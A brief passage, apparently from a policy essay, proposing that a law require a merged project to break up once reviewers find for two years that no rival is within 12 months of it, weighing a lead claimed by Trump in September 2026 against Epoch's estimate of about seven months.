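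All these rules would work better if the law also defined when the threat has receded. It could require a merged project to break up if reviewers found, two years in a row, that no rival was within 12 months of it. The lead that Trump claimed in September 2026 would meet the 12-month threshold, while Epoch's estimate of about seven months would not. Lawmakers would therefore have to choose how to measure the lead as well as the threshold, and do so before the merger, when none of them would know which answer would suit them.
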